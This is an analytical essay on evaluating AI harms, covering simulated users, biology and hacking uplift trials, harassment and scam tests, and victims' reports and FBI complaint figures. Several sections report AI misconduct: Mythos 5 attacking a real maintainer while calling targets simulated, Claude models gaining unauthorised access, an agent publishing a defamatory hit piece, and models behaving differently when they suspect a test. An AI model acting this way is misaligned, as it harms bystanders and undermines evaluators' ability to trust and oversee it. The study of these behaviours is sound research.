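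Chang and colleagues improved their simulator by training it on real conversations. On questions not used in training, the correlation between its accuracy and people's rose from 0.41 to 0.63 when the chatbot was GPT-4o, and from 0.39 to 0.65 when it was a weaker model. The training required thousands of conversations with the kind of people they wanted to simulate. Volunteers can provide these for mathematics questions, but an evaluator simulating people in a suicidal crisis would need conversations with people in that state.

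A patient who leaves something out could come to harm. In a randomised experiment by Bean and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, 1,298 members of the public acted as patients in ten invented medical scenarios. Some used one of three chatbots to work out what might be wrong and what to do, while a control group used any source they liked. When given the scenarios directly, the chatbots identified relevant conditions in 94.9 percent of cases. People who used the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, no better than the control group, and simulated patients did not predict this failure.

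These participants weren't ill, and people playing a role may behave differently from real patients. Someone with real chest pain can answer a follow-up question that the written scenario doesn't cover, but may also be too frightened to describe the pain clearly. We therefore can't say whether real patients would do better or worse. But simulated patients that don't predict how healthy people behave in a role play are unlikely to predict how sick people behave.

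The simulated users in these comparisons were too capable, which can make a chatbot look safer than it is, while those in the mental-health study had instructions to push for bad answers, which can make it look more dangerous. A simulated patient who is articulate and also pushes could produce an error in either direction. The phishing studies that combined role play with priming had a similar problem.

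The most favourable evidence comes from *InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI systems that interview people for research. Each simulated participant had a basic identity, 200 invented memories, and a low, medium or high level of each of six traits, including memory and willingness to disclose sensitive information. Five AI interviewers then questioned the simulated participants and 450 real people about weight management, Asian American identity or the use of AI at work.

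Across the 15 combinations of interviewer and topic, results from simulated and real interviews had an average correlation of 0.86 on 12 measures. The simulation was good at predicting, for example, which interviewers would ask leading questions. It was weakest at predicting how people felt about the interview, with correlations of 0.67 for their overall experience and 0.60 for their comfort. With only 15 pairs of results, the 95 percent confidence interval for the comfort correlation is roughly 0.13 to 0.85. The simulation also predicted less comfort than people reported. Correlation misses this kind of error, because it would be perfect even if every simulated score were exactly one point below the real one.

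The transcripts suggest the result was weaker partly because simulated participants tended to say when a question made them uncomfortable, and the interviewer moved on. Real people were less likely to tell the interviewer, and often reported the question or left a note in the survey afterwards instead. In an evaluation of harm, a simulated victim who objects so readily could lead the chatbot to stop before causing harm that it would cause a real person who didn't object during the conversation.

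Experts rated the realism of the simulated participants at 3.51 out of 4 and the real participants at 3.34, a difference that was not significant. Although the simulated participants seemed as realistic as people, they were relatively poor predictors of how comfortable people would feel, which is the study's closest measure to harm.

Ivey and colleagues also left hostile participants and those with mental or physical impairments out of the simulation, because simulating them is complex and the stakes are high. Their results are good evidence that simulated participants can help developers compare AI interviewers, but they don't show that a similar simulation would work for people in a mental-health crisis.

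### Two ways to draw conclusions about people

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two strategies that researchers use to learn about people from simulated participants. One is to make the simulation resemble people as closely as possible, check it against human results in one setting, and trust it in a related setting. The other is to assume the simulation is wrong, measure its errors with a sample of real people, and correct for them.

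Simulated participants can resemble people well and still be poor evidence about them. Hullman and colleagues discuss an attempt to repeat 156 psychology and management experiments with language models in place of people. The models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where people had shown none. At those rates, a significant result from simulated participants would provide almost no evidence about whether the effect exists in people. The share of effects the models reproduced fell from 77 to 42 percent for topics such as race and gender.

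High accuracy does not solve the problem if the mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose a simulator slightly exaggerates the distress of isolated people and slightly understates everyone else's. Its average could be right, but it would make isolation look more damaging than it is. Hullman and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a model that labelled data with 90 percent accuracy produced estimates that were off by about 30 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

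Hullman and colleagues consider simulations more suitable for exploration, where researchers use them to decide what to test on people. An evaluator could run thousands of simulated conversations to find replies that might encourage users to ignore medical advice, and then show a few of the milder ones to volunteers.

### Correcting a simulation with a human sample

The following example of the statistical strategy uses invented numbers. An evaluator wants to know how many people put off seeing a doctor after asking a chatbot about a worrying symptom. The evaluator recruits 500 people with such symptoms, lets them use the chatbot, and later finds out who delayed. A language model also predicts whether each person would delay, based on their age, symptoms and other details.

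| | Person delayed | Person did not delay |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted a delay | 40 | 25 |
| Model predicted no delay | 60 | 375 |

Of the 500 people, 100 (20 percent) actually delayed, while the model predicted that 65 (13 percent) would. The evaluator then has the model make predictions for 10,000 more people from the same population, and it predicts that 12 percent would delay. Someone who relied on the simulation alone would report 12 percent, which is much too low.

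One of the correction methods that Hullman and colleagues explain uses this formula:

corrected rate = human rate − λ × (predicted rate for the human sample − predicted rate for the large sample)

λ (lambda) is the weight given to the simulation. If λ is 1, the corrected rate is 20 − (13 − 12), or 19 percent. This equals the simulated 12 percent plus 7 points, the amount by which the model's prediction was too low for the people whose behaviour the evaluator could check.

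This removes the bias, but it doesn't necessarily make the estimate more precise. With the 500 people alone, the 95 percent margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points. Setting λ to 1 raises it to about 3.6 points, because the model is often wrong about individuals. The best value of λ in this example is about 0.45, which gives a corrected rate of 19.5 percent and a margin of 3.2 points. An evaluator would need about 590 real people to get the same margin without the simulation, so the 10,000 simulated people add about as much precision as 90 more real ones.

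Gains in published studies have been similarly modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas that combined 10,000 human decisions with 100,000 simulated ones. The result was at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions alone would have been.

The method also requires human data from the population the evaluator is asking about. Suppose none of the 500 volunteers had psychosis, and the evaluator now wants the rate for people who do. The model predicts that 15 percent of them would delay. Adding the same 7 points gives 22 percent, but the true rate could be 50 percent. The evaluator couldn't tell from the data, having measured the 7-point error only in people without psychosis.

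The formula assumes that the human sample and the large simulated sample come from the same population. Weighting can correct for a group that is underrepresented among the volunteers, but not for one that is absent. The people evaluators worry about most are often absent. The study that tested an AI in romance baiting, for example, screened out volunteers in severe distress.

Data on the outcome may also be missing. In the example, the evaluator found out who delayed seeing a doctor. But an ethics board might require researchers to correct any bad advice immediately, in which case they could only ask people whether they would have followed it. The statistical correction would then give a more precise estimate of what people say they would do, but it would not measure untreated illness.

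Even with the right outcome, the correction would only make the simulated people behave more like volunteers, including any extra caution or trust that came from taking part. Records of people a chatbot has harmed could supply some of the missing evidence. But an evaluator couldn't calculate a rate of harm from those records alone, because they leave out everyone who had a similar conversation and wasn't harmed.

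## Misuse tests with volunteer attackers or invented targets

To find out whether AI makes an attack more likely, evaluators have to study attackers as well as victims. They can't realistically recruit terrorists or stalkers, so they ask volunteers to play the attacker, or they test whether an AI system will act against an invented target.

### How uplift trials work

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to attempt a safe substitute for a dangerous task with or without AI. They can report the uplift as a ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it) or as the difference between the two rates. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the colloquial label for these trials, partly because the label doesn't specify which quantity researchers are estimating.

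*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the trial, 153 people recruited around Boston, who had little laboratory experience, had eight weeks to attempt tasks that model how someone could make a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial is not known to cause disease. Seventy-seven participants could use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

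Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without it. With so few successes, they had about a 36 percent chance of detecting whether AI doubled the odds of success.

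On partial progress, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). After seeing the data, the researchers chose a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, and they estimated an uplift of 1.4 times on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large uplift from these AI models, but it doesn't establish that there was none.

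*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much more uplift on computer-based biology tasks. Its 57 novices worked on difficult questions and computing problems related to biological risks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts working without AI on three of the four task sets with expert scores.

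Both studies used AI models from around the middle of 2025, so newer models can't explain the gap between their results. But the studies measured different outcomes. An accurate answer about a laboratory procedure is a proxy for carrying it out, and Hong and colleagues' participants also had to handle equipment and judge whether their cells looked healthy. Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. An evaluator who relied only on the computer study could greatly overstate how much AI helps in a laboratory.

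The participants' effort may also have differed. Zhang and colleagues paid most of the people doing written tasks by the hour, with no reward for good answers. The researchers say this gave participants little reason to cheat by using AI. But those working without AI also had little reason to persevere, which could have made the uplift look larger.

The evidence about hacking is less direct. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied 41 consenting contestants who used an AI assistant in a live 24-hour competition and received $10 each. It also tested AI agents alone on the same challenges. But it didn't randomly assign contestants to work without AI, so it can't measure uplift the way the biology trials do. Competition challenges are also built to be solvable, whereas a criminal may spend weeks on a company's network without finding a way in.

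### How volunteers differ from attackers

Volunteers lack a real attacker's reasons to succeed and stay hidden. The table shows the likely direction of each error, but none of these studies measured its size.

| What differs | Effect on the measured success rate | Effect on the measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers may have a stronger motive | Too low, if they would persist after a volunteer gives up | Unclear, since they would try harder with or without AI |
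| Attackers may have more time | Too low | Too high, if they could eventually learn the same things without AI |
| Attackers may have more money, or less | Too low for those who can hire experts, too high for those who can't afford a laboratory | Probably too high for those who can hire experts |
| Attackers fear arrest | Too high, because hiding slows them down | Too low if AI replaces a human adviser who might report them, too high if they avoid AI for fear of leaving records |

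Hong and colleagues' participants cared at least somewhat about the result. They received a bonus for completing the study and attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. But they could work only during those four-hour sessions, and couldn't study at home or get help from other people. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, and say that their results don't establish whether a novice could set one up or complete a whole project.

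The same gap can make a volunteer study overstate one of the two measures of uplift and understate the other. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 5 to 10 percent among volunteers, and from 40 to 50 percent among attackers with years to spare. The study would overstate the ratio of the success rates, which is 2 for volunteers and 1.25 for attackers, and understate the difference, which is 5 percentage points for volunteers and 10 for attackers.

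An uplift trial also doesn't measure how many people would attempt an attack, because the researchers tell every participant to try. If AI made a project seem feasible to people who would otherwise never have started, the number of attacks could rise even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed. The participants' opinions suggest how this might happen. Between the second and eighth weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with it became less convinced that it did.

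*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) concludes that recruiting a truly representative group for such a study is "probably impossible". It recommends using the trials to learn how uplift works and how different people interact with AI. Mook's defence of artificial experiments is similar. For example, a trial can show that novices struggle to recognise bad advice even if its results don't predict how many attacks will occur.

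### Harassment without a person to harass

Other misuse tests need no volunteers, because one language model produces the harmful material and another judges it. In *Echoes of Human Malice in Agents*, Padhi, Lu and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent play a harasser and another play the victim for up to ten turns. They based the opening messages on real harassment from Instagram and Twitter. A third model then labeled each reply as one of eight categories of harassment or as a refusal.

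The researchers recorded attack success rates of 57 to 64 percent with Meta's Llama 3.1 before retraining, and about 96 percent after retraining it on harassing conversations. The rate for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rose only from 98.5 to 99.3 percent, but it started too close to 100 percent to rise much. The test therefore can't show whether retraining weakened Gemini's safeguards less than Llama's.

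These results show that the models will write abuse when someone sets them up to. Insults were the most common kind of abuse after retraining, and the success rate doesn't measure how badly any of them would hurt. For a person to suffer, someone must want to send the message, the platform must let it through and the target must see it. Its effect would also depend on who sent it and what had happened before. A polite message from a violent former partner that mentions the target's new address could be terrifying, and a judge shown only the text might miss the threat.

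Padhi and colleagues designed a simulated victim to show tendencies such as appeasement and withdrawal, because these can allow a harasser to escalate. This helps test whether the abuse gets worse over several turns. But the victim can't lose sleep or close a social media account. Like the patients that language models play in mental-health tests, it provides no evidence about how people would feel.

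Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *Agentic Relationship Harm*, test a less obvious kind of misuse with 110 written prompts. In half of them, a user wants to manipulate someone, for instance by keeping them emotionally dependent. In the other half, a user who may be in danger asks, for example, whether it is safe to move a conversation to a private app. The AI should refuse the first kind of request and answer the second with protective advice. A test that rewarded only refusals would favour a system that refused to help people who might be in danger.

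In the attacker's prompts, the victim is only "someone." The judge can decide whether the AI offered to help with manipulation, but not whether the advice would work, so a clumsy message that would immediately scare off the target can count as a harmful reply. In the other prompts, the person asking is the one at risk, so bad advice could cause harm more directly, but no real person receives it.

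The researchers also tested a filter that replaces dangerous replies. With the filter on, the judge found no harmful compliance. But the filter used the judge's scores to decide which replies to replace, so a low count was expected, and any harmful reply the judge missed could still get through. Even with an independent judge, zero failures on 55 attacker prompts would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6.5 percent on similar prompts.

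### Real scammers and an invented victim

In *Victim as a Service*, Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) reversed the setup of the scam experiments with volunteers by exposing artificial victims to real scammers. They invented 37 people with social media accounts, photographs and life stories, and had a language model write their replies. The accounts never initiated contact. Over seven weeks in 2025, 4,725 scammer accounts contacted them, and the researchers held conversations with 568 of these.

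The scammers had not agreed to take part in a study. The researchers' university ethics board judged the risk to them to be minimal, so it waived informed consent and approved the deception. A person had to approve the first ten interactions with each account, so that a lonely person or someone who had written to the wrong address would not spend weeks talking to a machine. The researchers did not try to identify individual scammers.

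This design provides evidence about attackers that volunteer studies can't. The scammers chose whom to approach, used their own methods and expected to make money. Conversations with at least ten turns averaged 44 messages over about eight days, and the longest lasted 46 days. In 63 percent, the scammer asked to move to another messaging app. Scammers who gave payment details, such as a cryptocurrency address, typically did so after about 70 messages. A simulation that ends after five rounds, like the training tool for Chinese students, would stop long before most of these scammers mentioned payment.

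The researchers still influenced what they observed. They told the model to seem lonely and trusting, to insist on WhatsApp and to draw out as many payment methods as possible, so the scammers faced an unusually cooperative target. The researchers also deliberately left out scams that demand money straight away, such as fake tax debts. Only 6.7 percent of the conversations contained appeals to urgency or scarcity, but because of that exclusion, the figure doesn't show that scammers in general rarely rush people.

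Spokoyny and colleagues also found that conversations that moved to WhatsApp were much longer. Their medians were 55 and 73 messages, depending on where they began, compared with 19 and 21 for those that didn't move. Moving may have helped scammers build trust, but the most determined scammers may also have been the most likely to move. The researchers didn't assign scammers to apps, so they can't separate these explanations.

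The transcripts don't show how often the same messages would deceive a person. The invented victims had instructions to keep talking, whereas many real people would have deleted the first message. The invented victims also had no savings to lose, so researchers couldn't observe what happens after a large payment, such as whether the scammer asks for more or disappears. The study provides evidence about the number and quality of attempts in the formula for expected harm, but it doesn't estimate how many targets would act or how much they would lose.

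### When the tested model thinks its target is invented

An invented target can also change how an AI model behaves. A model that detects a simulation may do things it would not do to a real person, and so look more dangerous than it is. If it instead treats the scenario as a likely test of its conduct, it may be more careful than usual and look safer than it is.

The first kind of recognition can be mistaken, as it was in July 2026 when Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, found that the model had described its targets as simulated, although they were real people who had nothing to do with the test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people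 or organisations in nine of the 43 runs.

The researchers tested whether better information would have stopped Mythos 5 from attacking. They took the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's maintainer was real, and let the model continue in a simulation. In separate runs, they asked it whether the attack would harm a real person. After about four additions, it usually said yes. But with all 16, it still continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it did so in three of 25 samples.

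A model's answer to a question about harm therefore poorly predicts what it will do during a long task. Its stated belief that a target is invented may not explain its behaviour either. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant could also have that file. Every reason the researchers classed as clearly invalid supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

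Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says its surroundings are simulated. The incidents support this, since a model that attacks whenever it thinks a target is invented will harm people whenever it is wrong. But they don't show that models attack as often in ordinary use as in simulations. The follow-up experiments were simulated, and the researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the analysis because it recognised the simulation so often.

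### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, an AI model's recognition that it is probably being tested, resembles priming in phishing research. A model may change its behaviour if it suspects it is in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether it acts as its developers intend.

If a model suspects a test most of the time, evaluators have few runs to suggest how it behaves otherwise. Suppose an evaluator ran 100 tests and saw no misconduct, but the model raised the possibility of an evaluation in 95 of them. Zero cases in the other five runs is compatible with a true misconduct rate of more than 40 percent. Even in those five, the model may have recognised the test without writing that down.

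There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges in which the models could attack outsiders to reach their goal. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, but the possibility of an alignment evaluation came up in its reasoning in only 2 percent. That possibility came up much more often with newer Anthropic models, which attacked in 1 percent of runs or fewer. When the researchers read transcripts from their replication of the July incident, they found that awareness of a possible evaluation generally led models not to attack.

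The comparison between models can't establish how much of the improvement came from awareness, because the newer models may also be better behaved. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32 percent of runs, but in 89 percent it stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated. Its rate may therefore overestimate how often it would do this to real people, while the newer Anthropic models' rates may be underestimates. A ranking of these models could reflect their beliefs about the test as well as how they would behave outside it.

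Anthropic's audit of a later model, Mythos 5.2, links awareness more directly to the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that the company examined the model's internal activity and had a judge score each transcript. The judge connected awareness of a test to a specific choice or action in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. A choice influenced by awareness could be a refusal to do something harmful or a trivial change in wording.

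To measure how test-like settings affect a model's behavior, researchers could give it the same task many times and randomly vary how much the setting looks like a test. They would have to keep the target and the opportunity for harm the same, or they couldn't tell which change had affected the model. Even then, the result would apply only to the range of settings they could safely create.

Making a test more realistic can endanger people who never agreed to take part. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had given its agents internet access to match the tools an attacker would have. That access allowed Mythos 5 to reach the maintainer. The institute has since restricted internet access, which protects bystanders but could make its tests easier for a model to recognise.

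## What real victims' reports and complaint data add

The open-source maintainer whom Mythos 5 emailed in July 2026 had not agreed to be part of a test. Neither had Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on his character after he rejected its code. Real targets can describe what a consented simulation leaves out, such as what they feared and what happened in the following weeks. But we hear only from those who noticed the harm and chose to report it.

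### An attack on a volunteer programmer

Shambaugh's first blog post, reprinted in the AI Incident Database as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), explains that matplotlib requires every contribution to involve a human who understands the code. An agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change, and Shambaugh closed the request as a matter of routine. The agent then researched him and published a post that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition and included some invented details.

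His account describes a lack of control. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers, so no company could switch it off, and he thought it was impossible to find out whose computer it was running on. He also wondered whether an employer's chatbot would one day find the post and report that he was a hypocrite.

However, readers wrote to encourage him, one offered to help him find a job, and several reporters spoke to him. He also played down the effect on himself, writing "I can handle a blog post", but he thought terror was the appropriate response to what such agents could do to other people.

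Soon afterwards, in a second post also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh judged the attack more effective than he had first thought. About a quarter of the online comments he had seen took the agent's side. Those comments aren't a representative sample, but they suggest that the agent's post persuaded some strangers. The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the incident with quotations he had never written, and later admitted that AI had fabricated them. An evaluator staging an attack like this would probably not have thought to include a second AI system that misquoted the victim.

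The person who ran the agent eventually came forward anonymously. In a later instalment of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reports that the operator called the project a kind of social experiment and denied ordering or reviewing the attack. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack. By the time Shambaugh wrote, the agent was no longer active on GitHub, where it had submitted its code. The operator had been able to stop it all along, but Shambaugh couldn't have known that when the attack appeared.

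Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. He argues that the exact explanation matters little to people who may face such attacks. It matters more to an evaluator who wants to know how often agents do this without being told to, because Shambaugh's estimate leaves a 25 percent chance that this case isn't an example.

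The case also shows how one unusual event can become prominent. The AI Incident Database lists six reports of it, and at least three are Shambaugh's own posts. He writes well, understands the technology and had an audience. A victim without those advantages might have suffered more and left no record.

### Five hours on the telephone

Scammers can use AI to clone a particular person's voice. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a call that Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in Martinez, California, received one morning in May. A man said that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter and played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. Del Mastro followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several locations. The caller finally sent her to a grocery store to meet her daughter. When Del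 Mastro couldn't find her, she phoned her daughter, who had been at work the whole time.

Del Mastro told ABC7 News that the man was "barking orders". He told her not to speak and asked whether anyone was with her, possibly to make sure she had nobody to consult. She heard her daughter's voice say she was scared, and then "they just cut it off".

Del Mastro could have hung up at any time, as a volunteer can leave a study, but this was of little use to her because she believed her daughter's life was at stake. The threat was over by the afternoon or so, once she knew her daughter was safe. The police are investigating, but she doesn't expect to get the money back.

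The main evidence that the scammers used AI is that she recognised the voice. Cloning it would have been easy enough. Arshad reports that Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products in 2025 and found that four let its researchers clone a voice from public recordings without any technical check that the speaker had consented. But a terrified parent might also mistake a stranger's sobbing for her daughter's, especially if she heard only a few seconds of it.

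### Asking people who say they were harmed

Surveys can collect many accounts, including from people who would never write a blog post or talk to a reporter. For *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2025) surveyed 283 Americans with experience of mental health problems about how AI chatbots had affected them. The answers yielded 290 usable incidents, most involving ChatGPT. The effects interfered with daily life in 51 percent of incidents. They lasted a few days in 34 percent, a few weeks in 28 percent and up to a year or more in 8 percent.

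Most of the persuasion experiments measured people in only a single session, so they could not show how long such effects last. But the survey can't show how common the effects are, because it included only people who said that a chatbot had already affected them badly. About half of them reported disruption to their daily lives. That would be about 5 percent of all users if one in ten has had such a bad experience, but only about 0.05 percent if one in 1,000 has.

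Some respondents described a loss of agency because they found the AI opaque and unpredictable. Others felt unsupported. One person who took a personal problem to a chatbot felt worse afterward and "didn't think I had anyone to turn to". Another asked for ways to reduce anxiety and became more anxious when the chatbot refused without properly explaining why. A safety test that counts every refusal as a success would miss this harm.

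The respondents' accounts can't establish that the chatbot caused their distress. Someone who consults a chatbot during a bad week might have felt worse by the end of it anyway. Nearly all the accounts came from a website that pays people for feedback. Respondents received about $10, which may have encouraged some to report a minor annoyance as a harm. Chandra and colleagues stopped recruiting through another paid platform early because of quality problems.

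*How people are harmed online*, published in 2022 by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, draws on interviews with 46 adults who said they had suffered significant harm online and a comparison group of nine who had encountered similar material without coming to harm. Some of the unharmed people had supportive friends or family, or did not feel that the material was aimed at them. This fits evidence from trauma research that support protects people, but a comparison with only nine people and no random assignment can only suggest an explanation.

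To avoid upsetting participants again, the interviewers did not ask to see the harmful material, so they relied on participants' memories. Participants most easily recognised harm from a single shocking incident, but the most severe cases usually involved repeated exposure over a long period. One young woman joined a messaging group that claimed to support people with eating disorders and stayed for a year and a half. She left after a friend read the messages, and later spent about a year in psychiatric care. She had always been free to leave, in the sense used in consent forms, but the group had drawn her in.

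Another participant, Neil, was in his sixties and lost £3,000 to a romance scam over three months. He was able to stop paying when the woman's stories became implausible. But he was too ashamed to tell his children, had to work extra hours to make up the money, and still did not know whether she was a real person. The interviews predate ChatGPT, so they are more useful for understanding how online harm develops than for judging what AI adds to it.

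### Conversations that users chose to post

Records of the conversations themselves depend less on memory. In *My Replika Cheated on Me and She Liked It*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 35,390 screenshots of conversations with the companion chatbot Replika that 10,149 users had posted on a Reddit forum between 2017 and 2023.

The researchers found six kinds of harmful behaviour, including verbal abuse, privacy violations and "relational transgression", which covers conduct that would betray a human partner. Harassment and violence were the most common. They also classified the chatbot as a perpetrator, instigator, facilitator or enabler, depending on who began the harmful behaviour and how much the chatbot took part. A mental-health test in which the simulated user always pushes for a bad answer is better suited to finding a chatbot that goes along with harm than one that starts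 it.

These were real users who, as far as we know, were not following a researcher's script. But they chose which moments to post, and people are probably more likely to share a shocking or funny chat than an ordinary one. More than 10 million people had used Replika by 2023, so about one in 1,000 users posted. We therefore can't use the proportion of screenshots that contain harassment to estimate how often Replika harassed its users.

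A screenshot also usually leaves out most of the conversation, and it doesn't show how the user felt. Two users could post the same insult, one because it was upsetting and the other because it was absurd. Zhang and colleagues distinguish harmful behaviours from harms, and say their categories describe the behaviours.

### Images and rumours that reach other people

Some victims are harmed by material they have never seen. Ofcom calls this indirect harm and gives the example of someone sharing nude images of a person without their consent. In one of its detailed cases, a musician called Connie fell out with a friend, who then used a fake profile to send lies about her to people she knew. Connie found out when one of them confronted her in a pub. She was afraid to leave the house, and when the researchers interviewed her, she still didn't know how many people the account had contacted or what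 it had said.

Fake sexual images can leave their subjects with the same uncertainty. An evaluator can test whether an image generator will produce one, but not how many of the victim's acquaintances would see it, how quickly a platform would remove it or whether the police would act. Those later events may explain much of the constancy that McGlynn and colleagues heard about in interviews with survivors of image-based sexual abuse.

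The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts more than 75,000 submissions to its complaint centre in 2025 about a related crime, sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images unless the victim complies. The average recorded loss was about $115 in submissions from people under 20, compared with about $2,400 for people aged 60 and over. The difference probably reflects how much money the victims had, and is weak evidence of how frightened they were. Some criminals demand more images instead of money, so the recorded loss can be zero. The FBI adds that shame, fear and confusion often stop victims from asking for help or reporting the abuse. Not all of these cases involve AI, but they show that financial loss can be a poor measure of how severe this kind of harm is.

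### The FBI's first AI figures

The FBI also published its first annual figures for AI-related complaints in this report. It recorded 22,364 such complaints and $893,346,472 in losses for 2025. These made up about 2 percent of all complaints and 4 percent of all losses.

A complaint counts as "AI-related" here if the information in it refers to artificial intelligence. A complaint about a cloned voice would count, but so might one about a fake fund that claimed to pick shares with AI, even if the criminals used no AI. A complaint from someone who lost money to a chatbot posing as a girlfriend would not count if they believed she was human and never mentioned AI. The total therefore isn't a reliable minimum or maximum for the number of crimes that involved AI.

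The totals also don't match the detailed tables. The FBI gives each complaint only one crime type, but the AI complaints listed by type add up to 13,496, with losses of $799 million. The tables for all complaints have a similar gap, of about 240,000 complaints.

The average AI-related complaint reports a loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for other complaints. This doesn't mean that AI doubles what victims lose, because in the tables, investment scams, which are costly with or without AI, make up about a third of AI complaints but only a tenth of all complaints. The following averages, calculated from the FBI's figures, compare complaints of the same type.

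| Type of crime | Complaints that mention AI | Average loss if AI is mentioned | Average loss if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $145,000 | $117,000 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $224,000 | $122,000 |
| Tech support | 574 | $34,000 | $45,000 |
| Confidence or romance | 626 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| Phishing or spoofing | 803 | $13,000 | $1,100 |

AI-related losses are higher for some crimes and lower for others. Even the large difference for phishing may not be due to AI. People who lose a lot of money may describe what happened in more detail, and so be more likely to mention AI.

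The FBI compares the $632 million lost in investment complaints that mention AI with the more than $8 billion lost to all investment scams, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the gap doesn't show it, because many of the other scams may not have used AI.

Complaint data also can't show what an attack was like. Del Mastro lost $5,400, less than a seventh of the average AI-related loss, so her case would look fairly minor in a table of losses.

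### People who never complain

Most victims of fraud probably don't report it to the FBI. A survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which Arshad cites, estimated that 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025. That year, the FBI received 452,868 complaints about internet-enabled fraud, with losses of $17.7 billion. If the two sources covered the same crimes, the complaints would account for about 3 percent of the victims but 26 percent of the money. The average loss was about $4,500 in the survey and $39,000 in the complaints.

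The sources aren't fully comparable, because the FBI also receives complaints from businesses and people abroad, and surveys depend on what respondents remember and are willing to admit. But the comparison suggests that people with large losses are much more likely to complain. An evaluator who treated complaints as representative and complete would overestimate the typical victim's loss and underestimate the total harm.

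According to the survey, 12 percent of scams involved AI or a deepfake, compared with 2 percent of complaints to the FBI. The FBI's figure covers many complaints that aren't about scams, which could explain part of the difference. Respondents may also have been more likely to mention AI if they were asked about it directly. Both figures depend on whether victims could tell that AI was used.

Larger estimates don't necessarily add new evidence. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America estimated the true cost of online scams and crimes at $148.2 billion in 2025, about seven times the losses reported to the FBI. The federation also estimated $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud. That is also about seven times the FBI's figure, so the federation appears to have assumed that people report AI fraud as often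 as other crimes. The multiplier should be larger if victims of AI fraud are less likely to realise what happened to them, and smaller if news coverage makes them more likely to mention AI.

### Comparing victims with volunteers

Victims' records and volunteer studies both show shame keeping people quiet. The employees who clicked in Distler's phishing study told nobody, and Neil did not tell his children. Both sources also suggest that the worst harm can take a long time to develop. Ofcom's participants described months of exposure. The FBI describes investment scams in which criminals show victims false profits to encourage larger payments, then demand "taxes" and fees when the victims try to withdraw their money. The volunteer studies that lasted minutes or days could test only the beginning of such a process.

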